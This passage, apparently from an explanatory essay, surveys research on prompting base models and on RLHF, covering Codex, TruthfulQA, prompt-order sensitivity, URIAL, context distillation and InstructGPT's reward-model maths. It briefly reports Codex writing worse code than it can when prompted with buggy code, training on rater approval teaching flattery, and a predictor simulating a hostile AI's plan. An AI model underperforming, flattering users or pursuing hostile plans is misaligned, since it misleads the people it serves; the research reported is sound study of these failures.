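The researchers considered another explanation, that the buggy examples were unusual enough to impair the model's performance. They thought this unlikely because they had chosen bugs of a kind common on GitHub. Their conclusion that Codex was misaligned also required it to be able to tell when a user wants correct code. They did not test this, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise such a request.

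The setting is realistic for a customer, since programmers often want help with code because it has bugs. Codex would help them least with such code.

### Outputs that no document contains

For misconceptions and bugs, the training text does contain correct versions. A harder case is a request for something nobody has yet managed to write. People debating GPT-3 in July 2020 had already used fusion generators as their example, and a sharper version of the argument appeared four years later.

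In *Alignment*, a short internet forum post, Trott (2024) proposed a way to control a very powerful AI. Developers would train an extremely good language model and, by prompting alone, turn it into a chatbot whose goal was to do what some chosen person, after careful thought, would have wanted it to do. Trott expected the chatbot to understand what this goal meant better as it became more intelligent, so that it would not misread the person's wishes.

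One reply said that a base model would not do this, and would only continue the prompt as a web page might. The commenter gave the example of a page headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory". Prompt factories do not exist, so any text under that heading on today's internet is fiction, and a more capable model is more likely to detect this and write fiction.

Any blueprints of a fusion power plant that appear online today are fictional or mistaken, so the commenter argued that a base model would be failing at prediction if it produced a working design. But a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is standard material that people seldom get wrong or make up, so a model sampled at a low temperature should usually write a correct one.

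One defender of Trott's proposal replied that a language model can be seen as absorbing the knowledge of millions of writers, including knowledge they never state outright. On this view, the model does only predict text, but in the same sense that people are only clumps of molecules following physical laws, and people still have goals.

The commenter accepted that the model absorbs the knowledge but denied that this helps. In a molecular simulation of a person picking an apple, the simulated person ends up with an apple. But a model that continues the words "fusion power plant blueprints" predicts what people write on such pages. It uses everything it has absorbed to make that prediction accurate, including the fact that the page is fiction.

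This answer holds for the blueprints, but it doesn't show that a base model can only repeat existing text. Nearly every useful output is new in some way. No document contains a reply to this morning's customer complaint, but the web has many competent replies to other complaints, and a model can combine their style with the facts in the prompt. Even a defender of the argument accepted in 2020 that such a model should be able to do many things that no single person can, such as translating between more languages than anyone speaks. The argument applies where every existing document of the required kind is bad, which is true of blueprints for a revolutionary engine but of very little that businesses wanted from GPT-3.

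A user can try to get the blueprints by adding evidence that they are real, but a detail helps only if it is more common on real pages than on fake ones. Suppose the model starts with odds of a million to one that a page of fusion blueprints is fake. Six independent details, each ten times as common on real pages as on fake ones, would bring the odds to even. But a novelist can also write a laboratory's letterhead, a later date or a table of test results, and any such detail that is equally common on real and fake pages does not change the odds.

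*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people might use far more powerful predictors in this way. Conditioning a model means giving it evidence that the text comes from particular circumstances, in this case ones where a good answer is likely to exist. One use the paper discusses is having the model write plans, which people would then carry out, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity.

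The paper also describes a danger, which it calls simulation risk. To get a better output, the user has to condition on something less likely, and the model's prediction then depends on what would explain it. If the prompt presents a brilliant engineering plan, the most probable author may be a superintelligent AI, and that AI may be hostile. The model would then faithfully predict a hostile AI's plan. The paper still argues that conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than just hoping for one, provided the model assigns a fairly low probability to such an AI already existing.

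These proposals weaken the claim that a predictor can only return today's fiction. A model that predicted both the world and its web pages might extrapolate to documents from a better-informed future. But it would need to understand fusion well enough to write them, and GPT-3 did not. The proposals therefore did not help customers from 2020 to 2022. They also leave a user uncertain about who wrote the plan.

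### What prompts, training and human feedback can correct

Changing the prompt helps most when the original prompt caused the problem. Replacing buggy examples with correct ones restored much of Codex's performance, while asking for correct code without fixing the examples did little. But fixing the examples requires a programmer to find the bugs, and a programmer who can find them all needs Codex less.

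Prompts mostly led GPT-3 to avoid answering questions that invite misconceptions, rather than to answer them correctly. The helpful prompt cut the share of informative but false answers from about 79% to 42%, which would matter a great deal to a company giving medical or legal information. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Lin and colleagues tried six conditions on the largest GPT-3 model, and the best on this measure, an imitation blog post, reached only 24.0%.

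Training can change which answer is most likely, so the user doesn't have to find a special opening for the prompt. Developers can train the model on demonstrations of correct answers, or let it consult reliable sources, as WebGPT did. For code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests removing buggy programs from the training data, or labelling programs by quality and asking for the "high quality" label when using the model. It also notes that demonstrations are difficult to provide because most people find it very hard to write code without bugs. Automatic tests and formal analysis could identify good programs more reliably.

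Human feedback helps only as far as the people giving it can recognise the better answer. If most raters believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they will prefer the answer that agrees with them, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and RLHF will make the misconception more common in the model's answers. Raters who check the facts can avoid this. The person who took TruthfulQA gave false answers to only 6% of the questions, spending under two minutes on each, so checking everyday misconceptions takes fairly little time.

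Checking is much harder when a rater lacks the skill to judge an answer or would need hours to do it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared people's criticisms of code with those of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. On code with bugs that people had already detected, judges preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons. Criticism by people working with CriticGPT was preferred to criticism by people working alone in 60.4% of comparisons. This suggests that unaided raters miss some of a program's faults or explain them badly, and that a model can help them. However, the judges' preferences are an imperfect measure because a persuasive criticism may be inaccurate.

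The researchers chose code partly because it is relatively easy to tell whether a reported problem in code is real. A rater could catch known physics errors in a design for a fusion plant but could not confirm that the plant would work. Training on that rater's approval would reward designs that look right to the rater. Training on approval can also teach a model to flatter its users for the same reason.

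## How far prompt engineering got

A prompt that works on a few trial inputs may fail after a change that a human reader would hardly notice. In 2021, three research groups measured how serious this was for GPT-3.

### Small changes to a prompt

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples followed by a new case to label. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, so random guessing would get about half right. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried each set in every possible order. On a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

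The full-size model, with 175 billion parameters, did well on film reviews with almost any examples, but its accuracy varied much more on other tasks. The table shows its percentage accuracy over five random sets of four examples. The last two columns give the results after a correction that Zhao and colleagues devised.

| Task | Average | Standard deviation | Corrected average | Corrected standard deviation |
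|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review: positive or negative | 93.6 | 3.3 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| Encyclopaedia entry: 14 categories | 84.6 | 5.8 | 86.9 | 4.0 |
| News story: 4 topics | 61.0 | 10.9 | 85.9 | 1.3 |
| Question: 6 types | 60.2 | 7.6 | 69.7 | 1.4 |
| Does one text follow from another? (2 answers) | 58.7 | 11.9 | 60.4 | 8.1 |
| Does one text follow from another? (3 answers) | 45.2 | 19.4 | 60.7 | 6.7 |

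A standard deviation of 19.4 points means that one choice of four examples might give an accuracy of 65% and another 25%. Adding examples did not always help. On the question-sorting task, average accuracy fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight.

Some of this spread was avoidable. GPT-3 tends to repeat whichever label appears most often in its prompt, so a careful user would balance the labels, but Zhao and colleagues did not balance them in their random sets. Balancing the labels does not remove all the bias, because the model also tends to choose labels near the end of the prompt. In one prompt for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, three of the four examples were positive and the last was negative, and the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. GPT-3 is also biased towards words that are common in its training text. When it sorted encyclopaedia entries, it chose "book"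 eleven times as often as "artist", although the test had equal numbers of each.

The correction measures these biases and removes them. The user replaces the new case with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. For a real input x, the program then picks the label y with the highest value of

$$\frac{p(y \mid \text{examples}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

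With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review a 58% chance. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the corrected label is negative.

The correction raised accuracy on news stories by about 25 points without changing the model or the examples, so GPT-3 could already tell the topics apart much better than its raw answers suggested. On the two-answer inference task, accuracy rose by less than two points and stayed close to guessing, so the prompt may not have been the main problem there. The correction also helped in some cases where GPT-3 had to write a short answer, such as the name of an airline. Zhao and colleagues left open-ended writing, which would include advertisements and letters, to future work.

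*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested how the order of the examples in a prompt, on its own, affects accuracy, using balanced sets of four examples and models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. It averaged only 71.2% when telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, while a model fine-tuned on the full training set scored 97.0%. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues tried only 12 orders of two sets on the largest model, so its figures are less certain than those for the other models.

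They found no pattern that made an order good. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy on one GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next smaller one. Across all 24 orders of one set of examples, the results of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A customer who found a good order on a cheap model would have had to search again after moving to a better one.

Prompt formatting can also affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. The accuracy of Meta's openly available LLaMA-2-13B model differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. Typical differences may be much smaller, but the sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples, and after training to follow instructions.

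The order of examples in a prompt was still a problem in late 2025. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of ordering them, and reports that ordering is still significant and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. Ordering matters less to most users than it did in 2021, though, because someone who gives an assistant a plain instruction has no examples to order.

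### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

If prompts vary this much, a user can try several and keep the best, provided they can tell which is best. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested whether five labelled examples are enough to tell. The models had to complete statements of fact, such as one about where Dante was born. The test covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each.

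One method, cross-validation, puts four of the five examples in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth. It repeats this with each example left out in turn, then picks the prompt with the best overall result. The prompts it chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best available and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. A second method, which predicts each example from the ones before it, did about equally well.

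On the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. About one time in twenty, it chose a prompt that did around 40% worse than average. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including the original GPT-3 paper, had overestimated what models could do with a few examples, because researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose their prompts.

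A company could label more than five cases. If a prompt gets 80% right on 100 test cases, the standard error is 4 points. That is precise enough to reject a terrible prompt, but not to choose reliably between two good ones 5 points apart. With 1,000 labelled cases the standard error falls to 1.3 points, but the company could also use those cases to fine-tune the model, an option OpenAI had advertised from the start.

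All these experiments used tasks with short answers that are easy to mark. People used OpenAI's Playground much more for open-ended writing, where instability can matter less.

### People without practice

In most prompting studies, researchers wrote the prompts. For *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues instead recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums. One group of 36 wrote prompts for GPT-3, and another group of 34 did the same tasks themselves. Each group rated the usefulness of its own results from 1 to 5. The averages below are converted from the paper's 0-to-1 losses.

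| Task | Usefulness with GPT-3 | Usefulness without it | Which took less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a discount | 2.6 | 3.8 | Without GPT-3 |
| Telling a customer by email how an investment had done | 2.6 | 3.5 | Without GPT-3 |
| Suggesting a recipe from a list of ingredients | 3.6 | 3.6 | Without GPT-3 |
| Writing a song for a two-year-old | 3.1 | 3.1 | No clear difference |

Effort here means time, including the time to write a prompt, find the answer in the output and judge it. The recipes got equal ratings, although people mostly just named a dish and GPT-3 often wrote a full recipe with ingredients that were not on the list.

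The experiment put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in some ways. The volunteers wrote all their prompts before they saw any output, so they could not learn from a bad result. A third of the email prompts left out information the model needed. Each volunteer also had only three cases per task, which gave them little chance to recover the time spent designing a prompt. If designing a prompt takes ten minutes, using it takes one minute per case, and doing a case by hand takes three, the prompt saves time overall only after the fifth case.

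The experiment used davinci-instruct, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Unpractised users would probably have done worse with the original GPT-3. The study therefore doesn't measure how useful the base model was, but it shows that even an early instruction-following model saved most of these volunteers no time.

### One prompt for every task

A developer can spare users this work by putting a single prompt in front of everything they type. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt was 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without trying to optimise it.

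To measure the effect, Askell and colleagues wrote roughly 200 test questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, each with a better and a worse response. They checked which response the model gave the higher probability, after adjusting for how likely each response was without the question. The assistant prompt improved the results, especially in larger models. It also helped on the harmlessness questions, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The larger models seem to have inferred a general character from the examples and continued it in situations the prompt did not cover.

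Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, according to an automatic detector, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was included. On programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse but helped the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

Prompted models still made up information in conversation, and the largest ones improved only slightly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to mainly teach a model to imitate an honest-seeming expert. For example, a model might imply that it could book a flight, because a human assistant could.

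The assistant prompt also left the model sensitive to format. On Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, changing the format affected the score far more than adding the prompt did, and the difference in scores between formats was no smaller with the prompt.

Contractors then made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models in conversation. They slightly preferred the full prompt to a version with only one sample conversation. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the right place. The comparisons therefore don't show how much better the prompt was than no prompt, though the reason for the omission suggests the difference was large.

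This prompt is more than twice as long as GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, so GPT-3 could not have used it. Two of InstructGPT's developers held a contest to find a shorter prompt for GPT-3, but people still preferred InstructGPT's answers.

### Training the prompt into the model

A long prompt takes up context space and computing time on every request. Askell and colleagues avoided this with a method they called context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt the way the original behaves with it.

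They take passages X from a large collection of text and run the original model, p₀, on each passage with the prompt C in front. At every position, this gives a probability for each possible next token. They then adjust the copy, p_θ, which sees only the passage, to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that, for a single token, the prompted model gives 70% to a polite opening and 30% to everything else, while the copy gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. Training moves the copy's probabilities towards 70% and 30%.

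Context distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that lists of numbers are common, but does not learn to start a new document with 64. Context distillation would teach the model to start with 64, as if the list came just before it.

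The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, including toxicity. In conversation, contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. The method needs no ratings or new demonstrations from people, only the original prompt. But it changes the model's parameters, so a customer who could only send text to an API could not use it. It also can't make the copy better than the prompted model, except by chance, because the copy learns to imitate that model.

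### URIAL and its claim to match tuned models

The strongest claim for prompting came two years later, when Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) proposed a fixed prompt called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment") in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared which tokens base and trained models prefer, and argued partly from this that training a model to be an assistant mostly changes its style. If so, a prompt that demonstrates the style might be enough without that training.

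URIAL is a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. The answers begin by engaging with the question in a friendly way, then usually give a detailed numbered list, and end with a short summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond.

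Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table shows the averages over all six scores.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
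|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

On the two stronger base models, URIAL did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, and Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with plain examples instead of restyled ones.

The scoring may have favoured URIAL. Lin and colleagues modelled its sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used those models as judges. They checked the judges against people, who agreed with them in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, but people may also reward a friendly introduction and a neat list. Lin and colleagues do not recommend replacing tuning with URIAL everywhere, and note that tasks such as coding may still need tuning.

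### The retest

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to the official tuned versions of those models. The nine included the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both replies from 1 to 10.

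| Base model | URIAL, first reply | Tuned, first reply | URIAL, second reply | Tuned, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned version on the first reply only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the average of the two replies, it scored lower with all nine models. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-reply score rose by about 1.6 points, but URIAL's rose by only 0.1. This suggests that URIAL had matched the tuned models of 2023 partly because their tuning was not yet very good.

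Follow-up questions were the greatest weakness. URIAL's examples each contain a single question and answer, so they give the model no pattern for a second exchange. When Hao Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, the second-reply score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Hao Zhao and colleagues also tried adding many more examples, up to the limits of the models' context windows. Scores for the first reply improved up to somewhere between 10 and 30 high-quality examples, then levelled off below those of the tuned models. Scores for the second reply got worse. In tasks such as translation, by contrast, other researchers have found that models keep benefiting from many examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up the style of an answer from a prompt, but that extra examples then add little.

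Selecting the examples worked better than adding more at random. Trying 100 candidates for a fourth example and keeping the one with the best MT-Bench score raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-reply score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples selected the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the examples were selected using MT-Bench itself. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used for the selection, the chosen prompts still beat URIAL on Llama-3.1-8B, but two of the three did worse than URIAL on Mistral-7B-v0.2.

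Unlike in simpler tasks, the sample answers had to match their questions. Moving each answer to the next question in a six-example prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. A model that continues documents should behave this way, because a page of irrelevant replies naturally continues with another irrelevant reply.

Hao Zhao and colleagues then used the same examples for fine-tuning instead of prompting. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly equal first-reply scores with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match it. For second replies, fine-tuning was better on both models, even though its examples had only one exchange each. A developer with a few examples could therefore do well with a prompt for single questions, but a chat product needs more than that.

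### What a good assistant prompt leaves unsolved

The model has to process the prompt again with every request. If a question takes 100 tokens and the answer 200, adding URIAL increases the total from 300 to 1,311. Lin and colleagues point out that whoever runs the model can store the computation for a fixed prompt and reuse it, which removes much of the extra work, but the prompt still takes up space in the context window. URIAL would have filled about half of GPT-3's 2,048-token window. At the same ratio of tokens to words, Anthropic's 14 conversations would take up about 7,000 of the 8,192 tokens in its models' window.

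Long conversations fill the remaining space and also weaken the prompt's influence. With each exchange, the model's own earlier replies become a larger part of the text it continues. A careless reply is evidence that the assistant is careless, which makes more careless replies likely, just as buggy code led Codex to write more bugs. If each reply has a 2% chance of leaving the assistant's character, and the model never returns to it, the chance that it has left after 20 replies is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The low second-reply scores on MT-Bench are consistent with this, but they come from conversations of only two exchanges, so they are weak evidence of how fast a prompted model would drift over twenty.

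Rare requests are difficult because a short prompt can demonstrate only a few situations. Anthropic's result on harmful requests shows that a model can extend the assistant's character to new cases, but not how often it will. Lin and colleagues added five examples to URIAL, including one on safety. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but all its other scores fell. A developer who adds an example for each failure may therefore cause new failures elsewhere, and will eventually run out of space in the prompt.

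Developers using a base model also have to choose the temperature carefully. Hao Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 under different sampling settings. The base model gave much worse answers when the settings allowed unlikely tokens. With the URIAL prompt it was steadier, but it still did worse at a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. The tuned version gave similar results under every setting they tried.

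### Whether newer base models have learned from chatbots

URIAL needed a 671-word prompt, while Anthropic had used a 4,600-word one two years earlier. One possible reason is that base models had become easier to prompt as assistants because their training text now included conversations with chatbots. If so, tests on recent base models would exaggerate how well anyone could have prompted GPT-3.

A base model does not need chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data for an assistant prompt to work. Anthropic ran its experiment a year before ChatGPT came out. Llama 2 is also evidence, because Meta gave September 2022 as the cutoff for its pretraining text, two months before ChatGPT's release. Its 70-billion-parameter base model gave one of URIAL's best results, and did well with just one example.

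The MT-Bench scores also show no clear benefit from newer text. Llama 3 came out in 2024, after chatbot output had spread across the web, and Meta trained it on far more text than Llama 2. With URIAL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 0.1 points higher than its Llama 2 predecessor on first replies, and 1.5 points lower on second replies, where familiarity with chatbot conversations should have helped most.

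Some evidence points the other way. Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, both base models from 2024, scored 6.52 and 6.25 on first replies with no examples, within 0.7 points of their scores with URIAL. For the two Llama 2 models, going from a simple template to URIAL raised helpfulness by more than one point on a scale of only five. The newer models seem to need the prompt less, as they would if their training data had included many chatbot conversations. But the two studies used different questions and scoring, and the newer models were also better trained in general.

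A cleaner test would be to train two base models on the same text, except with chatbot output removed from one model's copy, and compare how much prompting each needs. Until someone does this, a base model from 2025 or 2026 that answers questions helpfully after a one-line introduction is poor evidence that GPT-3 would have done the same.

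## How RLHF trains a model, and what the first large test found

Context distillation can't improve a model more than the prompt itself does. RLHF instead trains the model on people's judgements of its outputs. This can improve the model more than any prompt its developers have tried, as long as people can tell better answers from worse ones and a network can learn to predict their choices.

### From video games to summaries

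In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone has to define the reward, which is difficult when people can recognise success but can't write a rule for it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a backflip. Most people can see which of two attempts is better, but few could write a formula for a good one.

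Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari games on comparisons of this kind, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person chose the better of two short clips, and a network learned to assign rewards that fitted the choices. As *B-Pref* (2021) sets out the method, it assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

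where R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards the network gives to each clip. This is known as the Bradley-Terry model. When the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. When clip 1 scores one point higher, it is 73%.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

Lambert credits Daniel Ziegler and colleagues with the first use of RLHF on language models, in 2019. They trained models to summarise text and to continue it in a particular style. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues concentrated on summarising Reddit posts. They started with a model fine-tuned on existing summaries, then applied RLHF using people's choices between pairs of summaries.

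Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the dataset's reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). A model that imitated the references perfectly would have won about half of these comparisons. Human feedback had therefore trained the model to write better summaries than the examples it started from, at least on this task.

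### Demonstrations for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected partly for how well they handled sensitive requests and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings.

The contractors first wrote the answer they wanted for each of about 13,000 prompts. They had written most of the prompts themselves, and about 1,400 came from customers. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the answers token by token, which produced the SFT model.

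In this stage, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen after one pass through the training demonstrations. But people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes, and OpenAI trained the final SFT models for 16. Skill at predicting demonstrations was therefore an unreliable guide to how much people would like a model's answers. The reward model's scores were a better guide, so Ouyang and colleagues used them to choose among versions of the SFT model.

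### Turning rankings into a score

To train the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since ranking four outputs gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The whole set therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, which OpenAI dropped.

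The reward model was a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI replaced its last layer so that it would output a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training reduced the loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the output the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other output in the pair. D is the set of comparisons, and E is the average over D. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives each output a score r_θ. K is the number of outputs the contractor ranked for that prompt, which form K-choose-2 pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

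| Gap between the two scores | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The loss is highest when the reward model gives a much higher score to the answer a contractor rejected, so disagreement among contractors keeps the scores closer together. If 73% of them prefer one kind of answer to another, the average loss is lowest when the preferred kind scores 1 point higher.

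This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score means the reward model gives an answer a higher score than the average demonstration.

### Training against the score

For the reinforcement learning, OpenAI used about 31,000 further prompts, all from customers, with no human-written or human-ranked answers. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model. PPO uses another network to estimate the expected score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer scores higher than expected, and less likely if it scores lower. It also limits how far each update can move the probabilities. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000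 answers, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512.

The training maximised

$$E_{x,y}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, E_z\big[\log \pi(z)\big], \qquad \ell(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy π is the language model with its current parameters, and π₀ is the fixed SFT model it started from. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), and ℓ(x, y) measures how much more likely the current model is to write that answer than the SFT model. The first average is over customers' prompts and the current model's answers.

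The term with β is the KL penalty. It subtracts from the reward when the model gives an answer a higher probability than the SFT model did. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the new model makes one token 1.5 times as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 1.5, or about 0.008. If it makes every token in a 100-token answer 1.5 times as likely, the penalty adds up to about 0.8 points, so the change increases the reward only if it raises the score by more than that.

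The penalty is necessary because the reward model learned from a limited range of text. If the language model moves far from that text, it may produce answers that score highly but that people would not like. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, both 0 and 2 gave answers that people rated poorly, and values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

The last term, with weight γ = 27.8, continues ordinary next-token training on passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some academic tests. In the results below, "InstructGPT" means the version with this term.

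### What the penalty implies about the best possible model

With γ set to zero, it is possible to work out the ideal policy for any prompt. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas below omit x. The aim is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

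$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to be maximised into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the ideal policy.

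Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the SFT model. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the SFT model's most likely answer is the one people like least. With β at 1, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by 2.79 gives the probabilities in the middle column of the table.

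| | Starting policy | Ideal at β = 1 | Ideal at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer with reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer with reward 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Halving β raises the average reward by another 0.41 points but nearly triples the divergence from the starting policy.

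OpenAI's β of 0.02 would push the ideal policy much further. If people preferred one answer to another only 52.5% of the time, a reward gap of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by e⁵, or about 148. OpenAI's 256,000 answers made up only about 500 batches, which may be too few to get close to this ideal, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the training than to how far it went.

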